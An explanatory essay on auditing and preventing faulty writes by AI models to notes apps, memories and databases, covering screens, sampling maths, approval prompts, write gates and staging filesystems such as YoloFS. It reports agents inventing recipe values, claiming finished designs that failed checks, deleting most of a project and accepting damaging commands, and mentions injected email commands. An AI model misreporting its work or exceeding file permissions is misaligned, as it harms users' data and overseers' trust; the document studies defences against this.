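On average, the separate questions found 21 percentage points more than the memory page, but the gap varied widely between products, and Claude had none. Even the separate questions missed some details. All three methods together found 81% for ChatGPT, so its memory page showed only about half of what it had kept.

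Jarin and colleagues also repeated the test with pasted texts, such as emails, that contained words like "remember". Copilot stored 65% of the details, up from 40% in the earlier test. An auditor who finds the word "remember" just before a memory should therefore check whether the user wrote it or pasted it.

Two made-up people are a small sample, and companies change these products often. The study also differs slightly from an audit, because Jarin and colleagues knew all 83 correct answers and counted an answer only if it matched. A user looking for false memories doesn't know what to ask about, and if the assistant says the user has a brother in Leeds, it might be drawing on a false memory or inventing the brother on the spot. Asking again in several new chats helps a little, because a stored claim should vary less than an invented one.

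### Screens and false alarms

In a large store, a program can pick out suspicious entries for a person to check. Some simple screens are:

| The program looks for | Possible cause | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `Ã`, `â€` or `�` | A program read the text in the wrong encoding | Portuguese words in capitals, such as "SÃO" |
| A language the user doesn't write in | A fault while the model generated the text | Quotations, names, language lessons |
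| Nearly identical entries | The assistant repeated a tool call | Weekly shopping lists, templates |
| Many entries from the same minute | The assistant wrote a batch | An import from another app |
| Unknown people, places or files | The assistant made them up | New contacts, nicknames, renamed files |

In the last screen, the program checks names against the user's contacts or a staff list, links against the files in a folder, and businesses against a map. This check could have found the Andon Labs employee who didn't exist and the restaurant whose address was a park.

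None of these screens would find the cumin, or "Manufacturing" in Nair's row. Counting how often each value appears can sometimes help find guesses in a database. If 12% of new customers were listed as manufacturers before the company connected the assistant and 30% were afterwards, the assistant may be entering "Manufacturing" whenever it doesn't know a customer's industry. The increase could also be real, for example because the company started going to more trade fairs.

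Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when bad entries are rare. Suppose 30 of 3,000 entries are bad, and a screen catches 90% of the bad ones but also flags 5% of the good ones. It finds 27 of the 30 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 2,970, which is about 149. Only 27 of the 176 flagged entries, or about 15%, are actually bad. In general, if *p* is the share of entries that are bad, *s* the share of bad ones that the screen catches and *f* the share of good ones that it flags, then

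share of flagged entries that are bad = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The screen is still worth running. At two minutes per entry, checking the 176 flagged entries takes about six hours, compared with 100 hours for all 3,000. But someone who deleted everything it flagged would lose about 149 good entries to remove 27 bad ones, and three bad ones would remain.

The same screen raises fewer false alarms if the auditor first finds out which entries the assistant wrote. Suppose the assistant wrote 600 of the 3,000 entries, including all 30 bad ones. Screening only those 600 still catches 27 bad entries but flags only about 29 good ones, so nearly half of the flagged entries are bad. Checking the date and author fields may therefore help more than improving the screen.

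### How much a clean sample proves

A user can also estimate how many bad entries a store contains by checking a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the store's 3,000 entries were bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be about (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a user who finds no errors in the sample can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For any sample of *n* entries with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

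A user who spends ten hours checking 300 of a store's 3,000 entries and finds no errors still can't rule out about 30 bad entries, or 1 percent of the store. (The exact limit is 28, because the user has already checked a tenth of the store.) If the user had checked only 100 entries and found no errors, the limit would be nearly 90.

The calculation also assumes that the user recognizes every error in the sample. If someone checks entries from memory and notices only half of the errors, the limit rises to about 2%, or close to 60 bad entries. This is another reason to check each entry against the conversation.

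Knowing the dates helps here too. If the assistant could have written only 600 of the entries, the user can draw all 300 from those. The check still takes ten hours, but if it finds no errors, there are probably at most about four bad entries among the 600.

Dates can also help narrow down which entries to check. Someone who saved notes with Claude between August 25 and September 2, 2025, when a fault was putting Thai and Chinese characters into some replies, could check everything from that period. Entries from the days after a user connects a new assistant or changes its instructions are also worth checking. Pages that the assistant has edited many times need more checking than pages it wrote once, and the quickest way to find damage in them is to compare the latest version with the oldest available copy.

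It makes sense to check every high-risk entry, meaning any about money, health, legal duties or other people, and to sample the rest. To estimate the total number of errors, the user then has to scale up only the errors found in the sample. Suppose 60 of the 600 entries are high-risk. The user checks all 60 and finds 6 errors, then checks 100 of the other 540 and finds 1. That one error represents about 5.4 among the 540, so the estimate for all 600 entries is 11 or 12 errors, or about 1.9%. Dividing all 7 errors by the 160 checks would give 4.4%, which is too high because high-risk entries make up a larger share of the checks than of the store. One error in 100 checks is also weak evidence, and it wouldn't be very surprising if the 540 contained 20 errors.

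Checking a sample of entries can't show that any of the others is correct. If a sample of recipes has no errors, it may be reasonable to leave the amount of cumin in the rest unchecked, but each label such as "nut-free" needs its own check.

### Repairing entries and finding copies

It is safest to correct an entry from the original message or document, not from memory. The cumin has no original amount to restore, so the user can ask the aunt, delete the amount, or leave it with a note such as "not from the aunt". A note like this is often better than deletion for other entries that nobody can confirm, since some of them will be right.

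Typing corrections by hand, or replacing one passage at a time, is safer than having the assistant rewrite whole pages. If an earlier edit damaged a page, restoring the old version also removes every good change made since then. Copying only the lost passage from the old version keeps those changes. Auditors make mistakes too, so an organization should keep the old text, the new text and the reason for each change in a separate list.

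A page deleted by mistake is usually recoverable for a while. Notion normally keeps deleted pages in the trash for 30 days. After that, the owner of an Enterprise workspace can still restore them for another 30 days by default, according to Notion's guide to data retention. Owners can extend this second period to as long as ten years.

Copies are harder to find. To correct Nair's industry everywhere, the salesperson would have to fix the row, the briefing and any memory that mentions it, and then start a new chat. Searching every app for "Nair" would find the first two, but it would miss a summary that includes her among "our manufacturing customers" without naming her.

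Logs of what the assistant read can help an auditor find copies of an error, including reworded ones. If Gemini opened the file with the error on June 4 and wrote a report a minute later, the report may contain the error without repeating any of its words. Notion's audit log records each time an outside AI tool reads a page, and Microsoft's Copilot records list the files that Copilot accessed. An auditor can look up each time the assistant read the file after the date of the error and check what it wrote next.

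Deleted memories also need checking. Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chat history and the saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each detail again. ChatGPT still answered correctly 27% of the time, down from 35% when they had deleted only the history. By the same comparison, Copilot's rate went from 25% to 24%, Claude's from 10% to 0.6%, and Gemini's from 10% to zero. In the accounts with pasted text, however, Copilot's rate fell from 33% to 2%. Jarin and colleagues don't explain why deletion on Copilot worked so much better in those accounts.

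A user who deletes a false memory can check whether it is gone by asking a related question in a new chat a few days later. The question shouldn't contain the error. "What industry does Priya Nair work in?" is a fair test, but "Have you forgotten that Priya Nair works in manufacturing?" repeats the false claim, and the assistant might save it again.

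## How to prevent bad writes or catch them early

A saved recipe is easiest to compare with the message that prompted it while both are still on the screen. Most preventive measures either make that comparison happen earlier or limit the damage a bad write can do.

| Measure | What it mainly stops | Cost | Would it catch the invented cumin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | All writes | The user copies text by hand | It keeps the amount out of the app unless the user pastes it in |
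| Approval for each write | Writes the user doesn't want | Time and attention | Only if the user reads the full text |
| A separate area for AI entries | Guesses mixed in with the user's own notes | Two places to search | No, but the user knows which pages to doubt |
| Visible author labels | Mistaking the assistant's text for one's own | Little, if the app adds them | No, for the same reason |
| Targeted edits | Damage to the rest of a page | Some edits fail | No |
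| Checks on identifiers and formats | Made-up record numbers, garbled text | Someone has to write each rule | No |
| A link from each value to its source | Invented content | False alarms | Yes |
| Reading the entry back | Lost, partial and repeated writes | An extra tool call | No |
| A regular digest of changes | Long detection delays | Reading time | Possibly, if it lists the amounts |
| Staging | Any bad change the reviewer recognizes | Drafts wait for review | Only if the user recognizes it |
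| Undo | Permanent loss | Storage for old versions | No, but it makes the repair easy |

Users can set up some safeguards themselves. Blocking `update_note_content` in the Apple Notes connector should let Claude add notes but not change existing ones. Notion connects an assistant to a chosen workspace, so connecting it to a separate workspace for AI entries should keep it away from everything else in Notion.

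Labels are more reliable if the app adds them, since an assistant may omit them. One label per page is also not enough for the soup, because it wouldn't show that the user supplied the lentils and the assistant supplied only two numbers.

### Checks that don't need the user

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied a simulated airline whose booking tools accept any well-formed call, even one that breaks the airline's rules. In 78% of the failures they observed, the agent left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error. They added four gates, small programs that check the database before a write and reject calls that break a known rule. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs produced almost the same gain.

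One gate rejects any write to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session. In a customer database, this could stop an assistant from changing a stranger's record because it made up a record number that happened to match. It wouldn't help with the two Anna Bergs, because the assistant read both records before it chose the wrong one. Gates can also reject valid writes. All 161 of one gate's rejections were correct, but only 5% of another's were.

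Reading an entry back can prevent duplicates, which occur when an app saves an entry but the confirmation gets lost, so the assistant saves it again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated such faults in two office tasks. At the highest fault level, an agent that retried without checking repeated an action in 72% to 76% of runs, compared with 20% for an agent that first checked whether the action had already worked. The check has to cover the stored fields, because an entry can exist without its amount.

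In the invoice task, the check compares the stored amount with the one in the agent's own call, so an invented amount would pass.

Agents often skip checks before and after a write unless the software enforces them. In *Soteria* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks, most often by writing a file without looking at the folder first or reading the file afterward. With enforcement, no task had a violation. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) lists reading the data back as the check for writes that an app silently ignores, but doesn't test it.

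A program can also check content if the request contains something measurable, such as the size of a 40 mm hole. It can't check the amount of cumin in the soup example, because the message doesn't give the right amount. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents in computer-aided design. In 22 of 156 runs, an agent claimed to have finished an object that failed at least one check against its requirements. When the agents had to verify their work with tools, this happened in 5 of 156 runs.

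### Checking a write against the user's intent

A permission settles whether the assistant may edit a page, but not whether the user wanted this particular edit. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that developers need a definition of a correct action before they can say whether their defenses are complete. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code, and an agent should preserve the user's intent all the way to the tool call. They propose four conditions:

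- **Instruction integrity:** every action comes from the user's instructions, not from commands that someone hid in an email.
- **Data flow integrity:** private data doesn't reach places where it isn't allowed.
- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant text in a source doesn't sway the agent's decisions.
- **Tool integrity:** each tool does only what its description says.

None of the 11 defenses that Qu and colleagues reviewed fully met all four requirements. They describe the standard as a target for comparing defenses, in reply to the objection that it is too strict for any practical system to meet. They compare it to how programmers define correctness for software that is too large to verify completely.

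The soup recipe seems to meet all four conditions and still contains two invented numbers. The user asked for the page, there was no attacker, the text went to the right place, and Notion's tool worked as described. Judgment integrity comes closest to covering invention, but its formal definition is

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

where *q* is the user's request, *d* is the outside material the agent reads, *δ* is an irrelevant addition to that material, and *J* is the agent's decision. An assistant that writes "2 tsp" no matter what it reads satisfies this equation perfectly. Qu and colleagues were defending against attacks, so they had no particular reason to cover plain invention.

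To catch invented values, a check must also require that every value in the call has support in *q* or *d*. The software could make the assistant quote the words each value came from, then search the conversation for them. This would catch made-up quotations but could miss real ones that don't support the value.

A simple check would flag every number in an entry that doesn't appear in the user's message. Suppose an assistant saves a recipe with 300 grams of lentils, 1 onion, 1.5 liters of stock, 2 teaspoons of cumin and a cooking time of 25 minutes. If the user typed "300 grams", "an onion" and "a litre and a half" but gave no amount for the cumin and no cooking time, the check would flag four numbers, and two of those would be false alarms. A program that can convert "an" and "a litre and a half" to numbers would flag only the cumin and the cooking time. The assistant could then ask about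 them or leave them blank.

No one seems to have published a test of this check in a notes app. The check would also miss invented content without numbers, such as a "nut-free" label.

### Showing more in the approval prompt

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file that it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, so a short prompt doesn't reveal the problem.

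Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each prompt design, judged 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
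| The same facts, organized around the combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, so the clearer lesson is that people need to see the relevant facts. In the soup example, a prompt could show the user's message directly above the new page, with "cumin" in the message and "2 tsp cumin" on the page.

Far fewer than half of the requests in ordinary use are bad, so users would refuse more good writes for each bad one they stop. If the same rates and times applied to 1,000 writes, ten of them bad, replacing the shortest prompt with the best one would stop about three more bad writes. The user would also refuse about 58 more good ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. The longer decision time and extra refusals may be worth it for payments, but probably not for recipes.

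A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks. The invented cooking time is also a silent defect, so a prompt that marks "25 minutes" as having no source would probably help more than one that tells the user to check carefully.

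### Reviewing memories before the assistant saves them

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets programmers review a coding agent's proposed memories. When the user sends a request, MemoSync first lists these memories and suggests whether each should apply to the current session, the project or all of the user's work. The user can accept, edit or dismiss each one. MemoSync also suggests memories from other projects, rewritten for the new one, and points out conflicting or outdated entries. It saves only the changes the user approves.

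It then shows the user which memories the agent plans to use for the task, and the user can add or remove some. While the agent works, it cites the memories it is using in its reply. Afterward, a separate check reports whether the agent followed them.

Zhang and colleagues compared MemoSync with automatic memory and with a text file that the user and the agent both edit. They had 132 people, 44 in each group, build parts of two web applications over four sessions. After each session, participants rated how closely each stored memory matched what they wanted stored. The average rating was 88% with MemoSync, 78% with automatic memory and 66% with the text file. MemoSync users also did better on the programming tasks, scoring 60% compared with 48% and 51%.

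MemoSync users inspected the memory about 70 times on average, compared with seven to nine times in the other groups, but didn't report a higher workload. When the comparison also counted whether each memory had the right scope, MemoSync's lead over automatic memory was no longer statistically significant. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from reviewing memories before storage, because MemoSync had several other features.

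For false entries, the main limitation is that the ratings measured what users wanted, not whether the entries were true. A user who misremembers a setting could approve a false memory and give it the top rating.

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. They valued the chance to take part, but some wanted fewer confirmations. One thought the system should save a clearly stated preference about naming code without asking again.

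A consumer assistant could follow the same principle by saving what the user plainly said and asking only about inferences. In the donated ChatGPT histories, 23% of memories were inferences or had weak or no support. If the software could reliably identify those memories, it would have asked roughly seven questions per person over the whole history. If it asked right away, someone who had requested bands like Nirvana would still know that the music was for a nephew.

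### How YoloFS holds changes back

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the source of the 290 reports of file misuse, also presents a possible remedy. YoloFS is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that organizes files, and it sits between a coding agent and the user's real files on a Linux computer. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS keeps any new or changed files in a separate store and leaves the originals alone. The agent sees its changes as if they were already real.
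2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version in case the return was itself a mistake.
3. If a command tries to open a file that needs the user's permission, YoloFS pauses it and asks about that file. The user can answer once or set a rule, such as read-only access to a folder, and can change the rules while the agent works.
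4. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and applies them to the real files, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't make this decision.

Step 3 is necessary because YoloFS can reverse a changed file, but it can't make an agent unread a password.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 small programming projects in which an ordinary command also did hidden damage, such as a formatting command that deleted documentation. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11. Without it, the agent prevented the damage in only one, by examining the program and asking the user first.

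In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One command copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of deployment. The damage stayed in the staging area, where a user could have rejected it. The test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many people would have.

An invented recipe detail is more like these three cases than the other eight. If the assistant saw "created: My aunt's lentil soup" after saving the page, it would have no reason to recheck what it wrote. A list of changed files is much more useful for catching a change made in the wrong place than for catching errors in the content.

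On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4, about the same as for OpenAI's Codex without YoloFS. The interruption figures count only the times the agent had to wait for the user, so they exclude the time for the final review.

### What a cloud app would need

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the same ideas may work for databases and web apps. For a notes app such as Notion, the company would have to build the staging area, because the user's computer doesn't control the company's servers. The assistant would work on a draft that it could read back, while everyone else still saw the old page. The user would need a comparison of the two versions and an approval step that the assistant's connector couldn't trigger. If a colleague edited the page in the meantime, the app would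 have to combine the changes or ask the user which to keep. Notion's tools for suggested edits may already provide part of this.

Drafts alone aren't enough when a change has outside effects. Saving a calendar event can send invitations, and changing a customer's status can start an automatic email. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds such effects in an outbox, keeps reversible changes in a temporary copy, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. In 45 workflows that the researchers designed to be risky, it stopped every rule-breaking effect in time, while methods based on existing defenses stopped 14. These workflows broke rules, such as those about leaking secrets, so the result doesn't show that the system would notice a wrong cooking time.

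*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effects that software can hold back, effects it can reverse later and effects it can't reverse. An app can hold a private note as a draft, and it can delete an event that has no guests. After an invitation goes out, the user can only send a correction, and the guests may already have made plans.

### Restrict, ask or undo

A blocked write does no harm even if the user never pays attention, which is a strong argument for restricting writes to old documents, tax records and anything else the user rarely checks. The main objection is that strict limits also block useful work, so people turn them off. In one of the 290 reports, a user disabled delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant write freely, but only within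 a limited area. It can still invent an amount of cumin in a recipe there, but it can't damage the recipes that the user typed elsewhere.

Asking the user to approve each write helps because the request is still fresh in their mind, but more prompts would worsen approval fatigue. Supporters can answer that the software should ask less often and show more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests allowing low-risk actions, asking about risky ones and forbidding some. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. In the soup example, the user could then say "never fill in amounts I didn't give you" instead of rejecting each teaspoon measurement.

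Risk ratings usually depend on the type of action, so adding a recipe would be rated low-risk whether it includes "2 tsp cumin" or "nut-free". The software would also need to look at the content.

Reversible writes let the assistant keep working and the user review many changes together. They also make data easier to recover, which matters because 40% of the reports with a known outcome in Zhong and colleagues' collection involved data that the user couldn't fully recover. But people can undo only the errors they notice, and the app may have deleted the old version by then. People may not check soon enough on their own. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

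Supporters of reversibility can reply that the software should show users the changes. Someone who reads a weekly digest and recognizes half of the errors in it will catch that half within about a week. In the simple model of detection delay, catching half of the errors in old notes takes more than two years. The app should compile the digest from its own records, because an assistant's summary, such as "Added one recipe," may leave out the detail that is wrong. A useful entry would be specific, such as "2 tsp cumin and 25 minutes: no source found."

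These positions conflict less if the choice depends on the kind of data. For recipes, the best compromise is probably to let the assistant write freely in a separate area, mark unsupported values and send the user a digest. The assistant should ask before sending calendar invitations or changing other people's records, because people may have seen the changes before the user can undo them. For a folder of old contracts that the user only wants to search, read-only access gives up almost nothing.
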